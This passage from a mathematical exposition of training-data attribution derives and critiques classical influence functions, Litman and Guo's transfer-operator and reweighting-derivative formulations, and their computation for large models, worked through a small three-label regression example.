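At $\lambda=0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes. Writing $H=\nabla^2L_S(\hat w)$ for the Hessian and $g_i=\nabla\ell(\hat w,z_i)$ for the gradient of the example's loss, we get

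$$\frac{dw}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\frac1n H^{-1}g_i.$$

Deletion corresponds to $\lambda=1$, so the first-order estimate of the change in the parameters is this same vector. (Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to an increase in weight, which puts a minus sign in front.)

At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Reducing the weight of $z_i$ upsets this balance, and the parameters move in a direction that raises the loss on $z_i$ until the weighted gradients balance again. The inverse Hessian in the formula converts the imbalance into a displacement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

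By the chain rule, the estimated change in the loss at any other example $z$ is $\frac1n\nabla\ell(\hat w,z)^\top H^{-1}g_i$. For self-influence this becomes

$$\frac1n\,g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

which cannot be negative when $H$ is positive definite. The sign is right. If the full model and the reduced model both have the lowest possible loss on their training sets, deleting an example can never lower the loss on that example, since otherwise the reduced model would have beaten the full model on the full training set.

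The inverse Hessian can change the sign of an influence estimate as well as its size. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of the training images on one test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to harm. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s. By the model's measure, these 7s were very different from the test image, and training on them lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

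### The step from full weight to none

In the running example, $H=1$ and the gradient for the 6 is $3-6=-3$. The formula therefore changes $w$ by $\frac13\cdot(-3)=-1$, from 3 to 2, while actually deleting the 6 changes it by $-1.5$. The ratio of the actual change to the formula's is exactly $1/(1-h_i)$, with $h_i=1/3$.

We can follow the whole path between the two weights. With the 6 at weight $1-\lambda$, the minimum is

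$$w(\lambda)=\frac{9-6\lambda}{3-\lambda},$$

and its slope is $-9/(3-\lambda)^2$. The slope is $-1$ at full weight but $-2.25$ by the time the weight reaches zero. As the 6 loses weight it also contributes less curvature, so the same small reduction moves the constant further. For any linear regression,

$$w(\lambda)-\hat w=-\frac{\lambda\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-\lambda h_i}.$$

The influence function is the slope of this curve at $\lambda=0$, and Cook's formula is its value at $\lambda=1$.

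The estimate of self-influence is worse than the estimate of the movement, because it also treats the loss as a straight line. For the 6 it gives a rise of 3, while the true rise is 5.63. Averaged over the three labels, it gives 1.56 against a true 2.92. In linear regression the error depends only on leverage:

| Leverage | Actual movement of coefficients ÷ estimate | Actual rise in the example's own loss ÷ estimate |
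|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 55.00 |

With a hundred examples per parameter, the average leverage is 0.01 and the error is negligible. When the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, most leverages approach 1 and the estimate of self-influence no longer usefully measures its size. The estimate can also rank examples in the wrong order. An example with residual 3 and leverage 0.1 gets an estimate of 0.9, and one with residual 1 and leverage 0.8 gets 0.8, but the true rises in loss are about 1.06 and 12.

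If we subtract the deleted example's own curvature, $\frac1n\nabla^2\ell(\hat w,z_i)$, from the Hessian before inverting it, the estimate of the movement becomes exact for least squares. In the running example, this replaces the Hessian of 1 with $2/3$ and gives an estimate of $-1.5$. But we then have to invert a different matrix for every example.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes a gradient of zero, so training must have reached a minimum. If we stop gradient flow in the running example at time 1, the constant has only reached 1.90. The formula at that point gives a change of $-1.37$ for deleting the 6, while a rerun without the 6 that stops at the same time ends only 0.95 lower. For models close to a minimum, Koh and Liang offer a partial answer based on a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. After a small change in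 the weight of $z_i$, this step is the sum of a movement that is the same for every example and a part that their formula describes. We can therefore still use the formula to compare examples, but only by their effect on the next Newton step, which an early-stopped run never takes.

The minimum must also be unique, because the derivative describes how one minimum shifts as the weight of an example changes. If the loss has several minima, retraining without the example might end at a different one, and we cannot detect this from anything computed at the original minimum. Koh and Liang rule out this possibility by assuming that the loss is strictly convex.

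The Hessian must also be invertible. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the zero-gradient condition doesn't determine how far the parameters move along it. Flat directions are normal when a linear model has more parameters than examples, and they are also common in neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observe that networks often have singular or negatively curved losses and that developers rarely train them to convergence.

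Even if all of this holds, the change from weight 1 to weight 0 must be small enough for a first-order estimate. A large $n$ makes each example's share of the loss small, but the table above shows that this isn't enough. The estimate's accuracy depends on the example's share of the curvature in the directions that its gradient affects.

The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested what happens when it doesn't, using a support vector machine. This linear classifier is trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples beyond a certain margin and rises linearly on the other side, with a kink at the margin. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion. Koh and Liang then smoothed the kink when calculating influence but kept the same trained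 weights. The new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss. Heavier smoothing lowered the correlation to 0.91.

### Computing it for large models

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for the ten handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which is manageable. With a billion parameters, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries.

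One can avoid forming the matrix at all. The product $Hv$ of the Hessian with a vector is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and software for automatic differentiation computes it at roughly the cost of a gradient. To obtain $H^{-1}v$, Koh and Liang minimise

$$\tfrac12 t^\top Ht-v^\top t$$

over $t$. The minimum is at $t=H^{-1}v$, and the method of conjugate gradients finds it using only products of $H$ with vectors. An exact answer takes $p$ iterations, but far fewer usually suffice. Each iteration still goes through the entire training set, so they also use a random method from Agarwal and colleagues (2016). It rests on the series $H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\cdots$, which converges if one first scales the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. Starting from $v$, the method repeatedly computes

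$$v_j=v+(I-\nabla^2\ell(\hat w,z_{s_j}))\,v_{j-1},$$

with a randomly chosen training example $z_{s_j}$ each time, and averages several such runs.

Estimating how each training example affects one test prediction takes a single linear solve. One computes $H^{-1}$ times the gradient of the test loss, then takes the inner product of the result with each training example's gradient. The generalisation gap depends instead on self-influence, $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, which needs $n$ separate solves unless an approximate inverse is available, because the vector multiplied by $H^{-1}$ changes with each $i$.

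Applying influence functions to neural networks first requires dealing with flat and negatively curved directions. Damping replaces $H$ by $H+\mu I$ for a small positive $\mu$, which has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights. In a direction with curvature $c$, the estimated movement is then proportional to $1/(c+\mu)$ instead of $1/c$. This hardly changes the estimate in steep directions, but in nearly flat ones the estimate depends mostly on $\mu$, which the experimenter chooses.

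The Gauss-Newton approximation is another way to remove negative curvature. The Hessian of a network's loss has one part that comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and another that comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The first part is the average of $J^\top AJ$ over the training examples, where $J$ is the matrix of output gradients and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The approximation keeps only this part, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. It is exact for a linear model. With squared error, it is also exact if the model fits every label perfectly, because the other part is proportional to the errors. The approximation can still be singular, so it usually needs damping too.

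Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the inverse practical to compute. For one example, the gradient with respect to the weights of a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent and approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of their second-moment matrices. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only the two smaller matrices need to be inverted. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, which K-FAC replaces with two matrices of a million entries each. The usual version also ignores interactions between layers. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects the estimated curvature along each eigenvector of the Kronecker product, which requires another pass through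 the training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with two cruder methods on GPT-2-type language models: GradSim, which replaces the Hessian with the identity, and TrackStar, which uses correlations between compressed gradients. They left out the EK-FAC correction because it hadn't clearly improved their results. Following earlier work, they also scaled all the gradient vectors to the same length so that a few very large gradients would not dominate. This scaling is reasonable for finding the training texts behind an output, but it makes the method unusable for measuring self-influence, since every example then has a similarity of 1 with itself.

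### The original tests against retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They then deleted the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, one at a time, retraining the model after each deletion and measuring the change in the test loss. The estimates closely matched the actual changes. The theory leads us to expect this because the model was convex, included a penalty on large weights, and had about seven images per parameter. The random method was also accurate with 10 runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were training images.

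Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence could help find mislabelled emails in a spam detection dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and simulated an inspector who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, ordering by estimated self-influence uncovered the flipped labels faster than ordering by training loss or at random. The test didn't compare the estimates with retraining, so it supports using them to find suspicious examples, but not to measure how much an example's loss rises when it is left out of training.

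Koh and Liang's only retraining test on a neural network used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST images. After 500,000 training steps the network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated and actual changes in the test loss had a correlation of 0.86. People often cited this result as evidence that influence functions work for deep learning, although later experiments found that they can fail badly in deeper networks. The test was also easier than full leave-one-out retraining, because after deleting an image Koh and Liang continued for 30,000 steps from the trained model's weights instead of restarting from the initial weights. Both models therefore shared the first 500,000 steps, when the deleted image was still in the training set.

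## The displacement of a prediction along the training path

Classical influence functions use only the trained weights. Litman and Guo instead follow the model's predictions from the initial weights onwards, and derive an exact formula for the displacement of an example using only the chain rule and one linear differential equation.

### Following the predictions through training

Let $u_q(t)$ be the model's prediction at a point $q$ after training for a time $t$, and assume that each prediction is a single number. (Several outputs per example only make the vectors longer.) Row $i$ of the Jacobian $J_S$ is the gradient of the prediction at training example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $J_q$ is the same gradient at $q$. Entry $i$ of the output gradient $g_S(t)$ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the prediction at example $i$, which is $(u_i-y_i)/n$ for half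 the squared error. The $g_i$ in Koh and Liang's formula is instead a gradient with respect to the parameters.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss is $J_S^\top g_S$, so gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate $-J_S^\top g_S$. The prediction at $q$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{du_q}{dt}=-K_{qS}(t)\,g_S(t),\qquad K_{qS}=J_qJ_S^\top.$$

Each entry of $K_{qS}$ is the inner product of two prediction gradients, one at $q$ and one at a training example. If the entry is large and positive, a step that raises the prediction at the training example also raises the prediction at $q$. The matrix of these inner products between pairs of training examples, $K_{SS}=J_SJ_S^\top$, is the tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 to study very wide networks, where it barely changes during training. It is constant in a linear model but can change a great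 deal in an ordinary network.

The output gradient changes too, since it depends on the predictions. If $B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the predictions, then

$$\frac{dg_S}{dt}=-B(t)K_{SS}(t)\,g_S(t).$$

For half the squared error, $B$ is the identity divided by $n$.

Once we have recorded $B$ and $K_{SS}$ along a run, this equation is linear in $g_S$. So there is a matrix $P(t)$, the propagator, that turns the output gradient at the start into the output gradient at time $t$. It solves

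$$\frac{dP}{dt}=-B(t)K_{SS}(t)P(t),\qquad P(0)=I,$$

and $g_S(t)=P(t)g_S(0)$. Putting this into the equation for $u_q$ and integrating gives

$$u_q(T)=u_q(0)-G_{q,S}(T)\,g_S(0),\qquad G_{q,S}(T)=\int_0^T K_{qS}(\tau)P(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Litman and Guo call $G$ the transfer operator. For a single point $q$ it is a row of $n$ numbers.

In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6 and a start at 0, every prediction has gradient 1, so every entry of the tangent kernel is 1. The initial output gradient is $(-\frac13,-\frac23,-2)$. The propagator shrinks the sum of the entries by a factor $e^{-t}$, so

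$$G=(1-e^{-T})\,(1,\,1,\,1),$$

and the prediction is $3(1-e^{-T})$. At $T=1$ this is 1.90, as before.

### What the terms of the sum mean

The product $G_{q,S}\,g_S(0)$ is a sum over training examples, and each term seems to be one example's contribution to the prediction. The terms of an earlier formula can be read the same way. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) defines a path kernel as the integral of the inner product of two prediction gradients over the training run. The trained model is the initial model plus a weighted sum of path kernels, one for each training example. Each weight is an average of that example's loss derivative over the run, whereas the transfer operator multiplies only the derivatives at the start.

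The two sums have the same total but divide it differently. For the running example at $T=1$:

| Label | Term in the path-kernel sum | Term in the transfer-operator sum | Prediction with the example minus prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Total | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The path-kernel sum adds up how much each example pushed the prediction throughout training. The constant never reaches 6, so the 6 keeps pushing and its term grows without limit as $T$ increases, while the other two terms fall to cancel it. The transfer-operator sum also includes how an initial error on one example changes the later errors on the others, and its terms converge. But neither sum gives the effect of leaving an example out, which is in the last column. Deleting the 1 raises the prediction, although its term in the transfer-operator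 sum is positive.

### When the kernel stays fixed

If the tangent kernel is constant and the loss is half the squared error, the integral has a closed form:

$$G_{q,S}(T)=n\,K_{qS}K_{SS}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-TK_{SS}/n}\big),$$

where the inverse acts only on directions in which $K_{SS}$ has a positive eigenvalue. Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first.

The formula simplifies further when $q$ is itself a training example. Writing $A(T)=I-e^{-TK_{SS}/n}$, we get

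$$u_i(T)=u_i(0)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}(T)\,\big(y_j-u_j(0)\big).$$

The diagonal entry $A_{ii}(T)$ measures how strongly an example's own label affects the prediction at that example, so it extends leverage to an unfinished training run. It starts at 0 and, in linear regression with independent features, grows to the ordinary leverage. In the running example, it reaches 0.21 at $T=1$ and grows to $1/3$. If the tangent kernel has no zero eigenvalue, $A_{ii}(T)$ grows to 1 for every example. The model then eventually fits any set of labels, so replacing only an example's label moves its prediction all the way to the new label.

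However, the classical rule for deletion does not hold under early stopping, because its derivation requires both models to be at the minimum of their training loss. Dividing the error on the 6 at $T=1$ by one minus the leverage of 0.21 predicts a displacement of −1.10, but the true value is −0.95.

### The displacement as a difference between two runs

Now train twice from the same initial weights, once on $S$ and once on a set $S'$ in which example $i$ is missing or has a replacement. The initial predictions cancel, and the displacement is

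$$\Delta_i(T)=G_{i,S}(T)\,g_S(0)-G_{i,S'}(T)\,g_{S'}(0).$$

Each term uses the kernel and propagator from its own run. If the two runs used different random seeds, the initial predictions would generally differ and the formula would need an extra term.

Deleting the 6 from the running example leaves two labels with weight $\frac12$ each. The initial output gradient is then $(-\frac12,-1)$ and the transfer operator is $(1-e^{-T})(1,1)$. The displacement is

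$$-3(1-e^{-T})+1.5(1-e^{-T})=-1.5(1-e^{-T}),$$

which is −0.95 at $T=1$ and approaches −1.5, the value at convergence.

The integral that turns this displacement into a rise in loss is a separate one. If $\ell_i(u)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the prediction there is $u$, the rise is

$$\ell_i(u_i+\Delta_i)-\ell_i(u_i)=\int_0^1\ell_i'(u_i+\theta\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\,d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ moves between the two final predictions and does not represent training time. For the 6 at $T=1$, the rise in loss is 4.34, compared with 5.63 at convergence. The integral over $\theta$ only rewrites the difference between two losses, which can be computed directly from the two predictions. It does show that a first-order estimate is good enough when the slope of the loss hardly changes between them. All the information about the training path is in the integral over $\tau$ inside $G$.

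### A path through datasets

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025), despite its similar name, integrates along a sequence of datasets rather than the path taken by gradient descent. The sequence moves gradually from a baseline dataset to the real one by shifting the labels, and at each point the model is the one with the lowest training loss on the current labels. The change in a test loss from the baseline model to the real one is then an integral along this sequence, and it splits exactly into one term per training example. Each term adds up how small shifts in that example's label move the minimum of the training loss, which involves an inverse Hessian at every point.

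Yang and colleagues mainly object that leave-one-out can give no credit to an example that the model fits perfectly. They show a regression in which deleting such an example leaves the fitted curve unchanged, even though the example is close to the test point, because its neighbours support the same prediction. They find this counterintuitive. For the generalisation gap, though, zero is the correct value, because the loss on that example doesn't rise when it is left out of training.

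Yang and colleagues also show that for squared error, the classical influence function is, in their terms, a single step whose baseline labels are the trained model's predictions, with the Hessian and the test gradient held constant. In the running example, changing the label 6 to the model's prediction of 3 lowers the mean by 1, which matches the influence estimate for deleting the 6.

For their own baseline, Yang and colleagues train the model briefly to do worse on the test example, with a penalty that keeps the training loss low, and use the resulting predictions as labels. They approximate the integral with a few datasets and train each intermediate model for only one epoch. To test the scores, they retrain on random subsets of the data and compute the rank correlation between the actual test losses and the sums of the scores over each subset. On a linear regression with 100 examples,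 their method and the influence function had almost equal correlations (0.859 and 0.856) when the training labels had little noise. With noisy training labels and clean test labels, the correlation was 0.768 for their method and 0.423 for the influence function.

On 5,000 handwritten digits with a four-layer network, the correlation was only 0.16, but still higher than 0.10 for the influence function and 0.14 for TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over a training run. For finding mislabelled digits, the gain over the influence function was small, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 compared with 0.869. That test used self-influence, for which the usual baseline isn't feasible, so each example had its own baseline after a single gradient step.

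With a fixed kernel, predictions are linear in the labels, so the path that moves the labels from the model's initial predictions to their real values divides up a prediction exactly as the transfer operator does. In the running example at convergence, both give $\frac13$, $\frac23$ and 2. The two divisions generally differ when the kernel depends on the labels, as it does in a network that learns features.

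### Splitting the displacement in two

When $S'$ replaces example $i$, it has the same size as $S$, and Litman and Guo can rearrange the formula. For a loss that is an average over examples, only one entry of the initial output gradient changes. Call the old entry minus the new one $\delta_i$, and let $G^{(i)}_{i,S}$ be the entry of $G_{i,S}$ that multiplies it. Then

$$\Delta_i=G^{(i)}_{i,S}\,\delta_i+\big(G_{i,S}-G_{i,S'}\big)\,g_{S'}(0).$$

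The first term is the effect of the replaced example's initial gradient, carried along the original run, and the second is the effect of the change in the transfer operator. The split does not apply directly to deletion, because the two operators then have different numbers of columns and the weight of each remaining example changes from $1/n$ to $1/(n-1)$.

Three small replacements show what each term measures. The first changes the label 6 to 9 in the running example. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so the second term is zero. The first term is $1-e^{-T}$, so the prediction at convergence rises from 3 to 4.

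Now suppose every example has a feature $x=1$ and the model predicts $wx$, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose the third example is then replaced by one with the same label 6 but with $x=2$. The initial prediction is 0 in both cases, so the initial gradient is the same and the first term is zero. But each unit of error on the new example has twice the effect on $w$. The converged value of $w$ falls from 3 to 2.5, and the whole displacement of −0.5 comes from the second term. So even in a linear model, the initial gradient does not capture everything an example contributes.

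In the third case, the prediction is $w^2$ instead of $w$, training starts from $w=1$, and a 9 again replaces the 6. Every entry of the tangent kernel is now $4w^2$, which grows during training. If training stops at $T=0.1$, the prediction is 1.87 with the 6 and 2.49 with the 9, so the displacement is 0.62. The first term gives 0.44 of this. The other 0.18 arises because the larger label raises $w$ faster, which enlarges the kernel and speeds up the rest of training.

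Litman and Guo propose a second split, for which we need to know how much loss training removed in each direction.

### Directions that drop out

Litman and Guo define the cumulative dissipation as

$$W_S=\int_0^T P(\tau)^\top K_{SS}(\tau)P(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Applied to the initial output gradient, $g_S(0)^\top W_S\,g_S(0)$ is the total fall in training loss. For any other direction $h$,

$$h^\top W_S h=\int_0^T\big\|J_S(\tau)^\top P(\tau)h\big\|^2d\tau.$$

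If training removed no loss along a direction $h$, then $J_S^\top Ph$ must be zero at almost every moment of training, so an error along $h$ never moved the parameters. The integrand of $G_{q,S}h$ is $J_qJ_S^\top Ph$, which contains the same factor, so $G_{q,S}h$ is also zero and the error cannot have moved any prediction. Litman and Guo call such directions the reservoir.

In the running example, the reservoir consists of all directions whose entries add up to zero. The labels 0, 3 and 6 have the same mean as 1, 2 and 6, so they lead to the same model throughout training. The errors that remain at convergence, 2, 1 and −3, also lie entirely in the reservoir, since a single constant cannot reduce one of them without increasing another.

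Two things limit how much this simplifies the displacement. First, each dataset has its own reservoir, so if the change in the initial gradient lies in the reservoir of $S$, the first term of the split vanishes, but the second need not. Second, the reservoir may contain only the zero vector. Amir (2026) points out in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that this happens if all eigenvalues of the tangent kernel stay above some positive number for any stretch of training, which may well be the case for a network that can fit arbitrary labels.

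Amir therefore bounds the effect of directions in which training removed only a little loss. For a single prediction under ordinary gradient flow, the bound reads

$$\big(G_{q,S}h\big)^2\le\left(\int_0^T\|J_q(\tau)\|^2d\tau\right)h^\top W_Sh.$$

In the running example at $T=1$, with the initial output gradient as $h$, the left side of the bound is 3.60 and the right side is 3.89. The bound loosens over time because the integral keeps growing after the prediction has settled.

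### Content and channel

The second split uses a vector $c_S=W_S^{1/2}g_S(0)$, whose squared length is the training loss that the run removed. Litman and Guo treat it as the learned content. A second factor, $C_{i,S}=G_{i,S}W_S^{\dagger/2}$, is the channel through which the prediction at example $i$ sees that content. (The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which ignores the reservoir.) Their product is $G_{i,S}\,g_S(0)$, so

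$$\Delta_i=C_{i,S}\,(c_S-c_{S'})+(C_{i,S}-C_{i,S'})\,c_{S'}.$$

Litman and Guo describe the first term as the change in what the model learned and the second as the change in how example $i$ observes it.

The sizes of the content and channel terms depend on how we divide the displacement, although their names suggest two separate causes. For example, the replacement that kept the label 6 and changed the feature from 1 to 2 has a displacement of −0.5 at convergence. The earlier split attributes 0 to the initial gradient and −0.5 to the change in the operator, while the new one attributes +0.33 to content and −0.83 to the channel. Both splits are algebraically correct, so it seems safer to interpret the displacement itself, which is the same under either.

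### How far the exactness goes

Litman and Guo say that their operator form "remains exact" even when the tangent kernel changes by as much as its own size. This is true for the formula above because its derivation doesn't assume a constant kernel. In one of their experiments, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times its initial size and ended at 2.4 times. They used the transfer operator and its counterpart for the training predictions to build a matrix that converts movements of the training predictions into movements of the test predictions. The predicted test movements had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. In theory, the error should be zero for squared loss under gradient flow, so this error is presumably numerical.

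This experiment checks the calculation more than it tests prediction, because the matrix already contains the gradients at the test points along the whole run. Without those gradients, the training run would not determine how far the predictions move. Litman and Guo show this by constructing two networks with identical training runs whose predictions at a held-out point move by different amounts. The experiment also follows a single training set, so it doesn't test the difference between two runs.

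Real training takes finite steps, so the gradient-flow formula is only an approximation. With ten steps of size 0.1, the running example ends at 1.95 instead of 1.90, and the displacement from deleting the 6 is −0.98 instead of −0.95. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) corrects this by joining successive weights with straight lines. Along each line, it compares the changing gradient of the test prediction with the training gradients at the start of the step. For full-batch gradient descent, the same method turns the propagator into a product of matrices, one per step, and the transfer operator into a sum, with no error from the step size.

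Amir's version allows a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient before each step, but leaves out momentum and weight decay because they would add terms to the equations. The identity between the expected gap and the average rise in loss does not depend on these equations, so it holds for any optimiser.

The more serious limit is that the propagator alone does not generally give the outcome of a second run with a different initial gradient. It accepts any vector, but its coefficients come from the run that took place. Amir notes that a run with another initial gradient would generally have other coefficients, and that the propagator is not in general the derivative of the training process with respect to its starting point. Using only the recorded operator keeps the first term of the split and drops the second, which misses 30% of the displacement in the example with $w^2$.

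Litman and Guo blur this distinction in their main text. They write that the operator for the original training set "becomes the leave-one-out displacement", but the formula in their appendix subtracts a second operator that belongs to the altered set. They also say that the split turns stability bounds into computable, run-specific quantities. Their bound adds the sizes of the two terms. The second term is the size of the change in $G$ times the size of the initial gradient on the whole altered training set. Only the first term has an explicit factor of $1/n$. Nothing in the bound guarantees that the second is small, and computing it requires the path of the altered run.

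Anyone who has trained the second model can find the displacement without the formula, by evaluating both models at example $i$ and subtracting. The formula is useful for theory because it explains how the two runs come to differ, but it doesn't avoid retraining. Averaging the displacement over the training set would take $n$ further runs, one for each example, as Litman and Guo acknowledge in the appendix. For a practical estimate, they use the derivative with respect to an example's weight, which needs only the original run.

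## The reweighting derivative from a single run

Litman and Guo's derivative measures how fast the final predictions and losses change when the weight of one example falls slightly. Koh and Liang differentiate the minimum of the training loss with respect to the same weight, whereas Litman and Guo differentiate the outcome of the run, which may have stopped well before any minimum.

### Following a small change forward

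Suppose we train on the downweighted loss $L_S(w)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\ell_j(w)$, where $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$, from the usual initial weights and for the usual time $T$. Let $v_j(t)$ be the derivative of the parameters at time $t$ with respect to $\lambda$, taken at $\lambda=0$. Differentiating the equation for gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv_j}{dt}=-H(t)\,v_j+\frac1n\nabla\ell_j(w(t)),\qquad v_j(0)=0,$$

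where $H(t)$ is the Hessian of the training loss at the point $w(t)$ on the original path.

The last term is the contribution of example $j$ to the update at time $t$, which is missing when the example is removed. The term with the Hessian describes how the rest of training responds to the shift that has built up so far. Where the loss curves upwards, training partly undoes the shift.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* gave the same equation, apart from a factor of $n$, a year before Litman and Guo. It also gave a version for stochastic gradient descent that updates $v_j$ alongside the parameters and needs only the current values of both, so the extra memory does not grow with the length of training. One such calculation gives the effect of example $j$ on every prediction, but anyone who has not chosen $j$ before training starts has to run the training again.

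In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6, the solution for the 6 is

$$v_6(T)=-(1-e^{-T})-Te^{-T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is exactly −1. Deleting the 6 moves the constant by −0.95, and reducing its weight to zero moves it by −1.17. The two differ because setting the weight to zero also slows the rest of training.

The derivative includes the change in the tangent kernel, though only to first order, while the recorded transfer operator leaves it out. In the earlier example where the prediction is $w^2$ and a 9 replaces the 6, that operator accounted for 0.44 of a displacement of 0.62. If we change the last term of the forward equation to describe a small change of label, and scale the result up to the full change from 6 to 9, we get 0.55. The improvement comes from the Hessian, which includes the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, which the propagator omits.

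### The same number from a backward equation

We often want the effect of every training example on one particular loss. We would have to solve the forward equation separately for each example, but solving a backward equation once gives all of the effects.

Let $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(w(T))$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ at the end of training, and define $a_i(t)$ by

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=H(t)\,a_i,\qquad a_i(T)=g_i.$$

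We solve this backward from $t = T$ to $t = 0$. The vector $a_i(t)$ is the sensitivity of the final loss on example $i$ to a small shift of the parameters at time $t$. At the end of training, that sensitivity is the gradient of the loss on example $i$.

To connect the two equations, differentiate the inner product of $a_i$ and $v_j$. The Hessian is symmetric, so its two contributions cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a_i^\top v_j\big)=a_i^\top Hv_j-a_i^\top Hv_j+\frac1n a_i^\top\nabla\ell_j=\frac1n a_i^\top\nabla\ell_j.$$

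The inner product is zero at the start, because $v_j(0)=0$. At the end it is $g_i^\top v_j(T)$, the derivative we want. Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$g_i^\top v_j(T)=\frac1n\int_0^T a_i(\tau)^\top\nabla\ell_j(w(\tau))\,d\tau.$$

The vector $a_i$ does not depend on $j$, so one backward solution gives the effect of every training example on the loss at $i$.

This is an instance of the adjoint method, a general way to differentiate the end state of a differential equation. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) presents the method for any state $x$ that changes at a rate $f$. The backward equation is then $\dot a=-(\partial f/\partial x)^\top a$, and setting $f=-\nabla L_S$ gives the equation above.

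The backward equation needs the Hessian at every earlier point of the path. Storing the whole path would take 400 terabytes for a model with a billion four-byte parameters trained for 100,000 steps. Running gradient flow in reverse from the final weights would recover the path in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies rounding errors, because training moves different starting points closer together wherever the loss curves upwards. In the running example, the constant differs from 3 by about six billionths after a time of 20. Single precision rounds it to exactly 3, and the reverse flow then stays at 3.

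A common compromise is checkpointing, which stores some points along the path and recomputes the stretches between them. For most practical settings, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* recommends combining checkpointing with differentiating the actual discrete steps instead of the continuous equation.

### The self-influence matrix

The derivatives $g_i^\top v_j(T)$ are the entries of Litman and Guo's self-influence matrix,

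$$\mathsf J_{ij}=\frac1n\int_0^T a_i(\tau)^\top\nabla\ell_j(w(\tau))\,d\tau,$$

which is unrelated to the Jacobians $J_S$ and $J_q$. A positive entry means that reducing the weight of example $j$ raises the loss on example $i$. To measure the effect on some other loss, such as an error that differs from the training loss, one replaces $g_i$ by the gradient of that loss.

In the running example at convergence, $\mathsf J_{ij}$ is one third of the product of the residuals of examples $i$ and $j$:

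| | Downweight the 1 | Downweight the 2 | Downweight the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −2.00 |
| Loss on the 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Loss on the 6 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

The 1 and the 2 lower each other's loss, since both pull the constant down, and the 6 raises the loss on both. Every row adds up to zero. At a minimum of the training loss, reducing the weights on all the examples by the same fraction does not move the parameters, so the effects on each example's loss cancel.

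Neither the symmetry nor the zero sums hold when training stops early. At $T=1$, the entry for the loss on the 1 when we downweight the 6 is −0.90, while the entry for the reverse case is −0.22.

### The classical formula as a limit

Suppose that the Hessian is constant and positive definite, and that the path has already settled at the minimum, so that the gradient of each example's loss stays at its final value. The backward equation then has the solution $a_i(\tau)=e^{-H(T-\tau)}g_i$, and the integral becomes

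$$\mathsf J_{ij}=\frac1n\,g_i^\top\left(\int_0^Te^{-H(T-\tau)}d\tau\right)g_j=\frac1n\,g_i^\top H^{-1}\big(I-e^{-HT}\big)g_j.$$

As $T$ grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves $\frac1n g_i^\top H^{-1}g_j$, which is Koh and Liang's formula. The inverse Hessian therefore sums the shifts that example $j$ would cause if training stayed at the minimum forever, with each shift fading as training continues.

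A real run has to reach the minimum first. In the running example, getting there adds the term $-Te^{-T}$ to $v_6(T)$. This term makes up more than a third of the total at $T=1$, but less than a thousandth at $T=10$.

### Positive, zero and negative curvature

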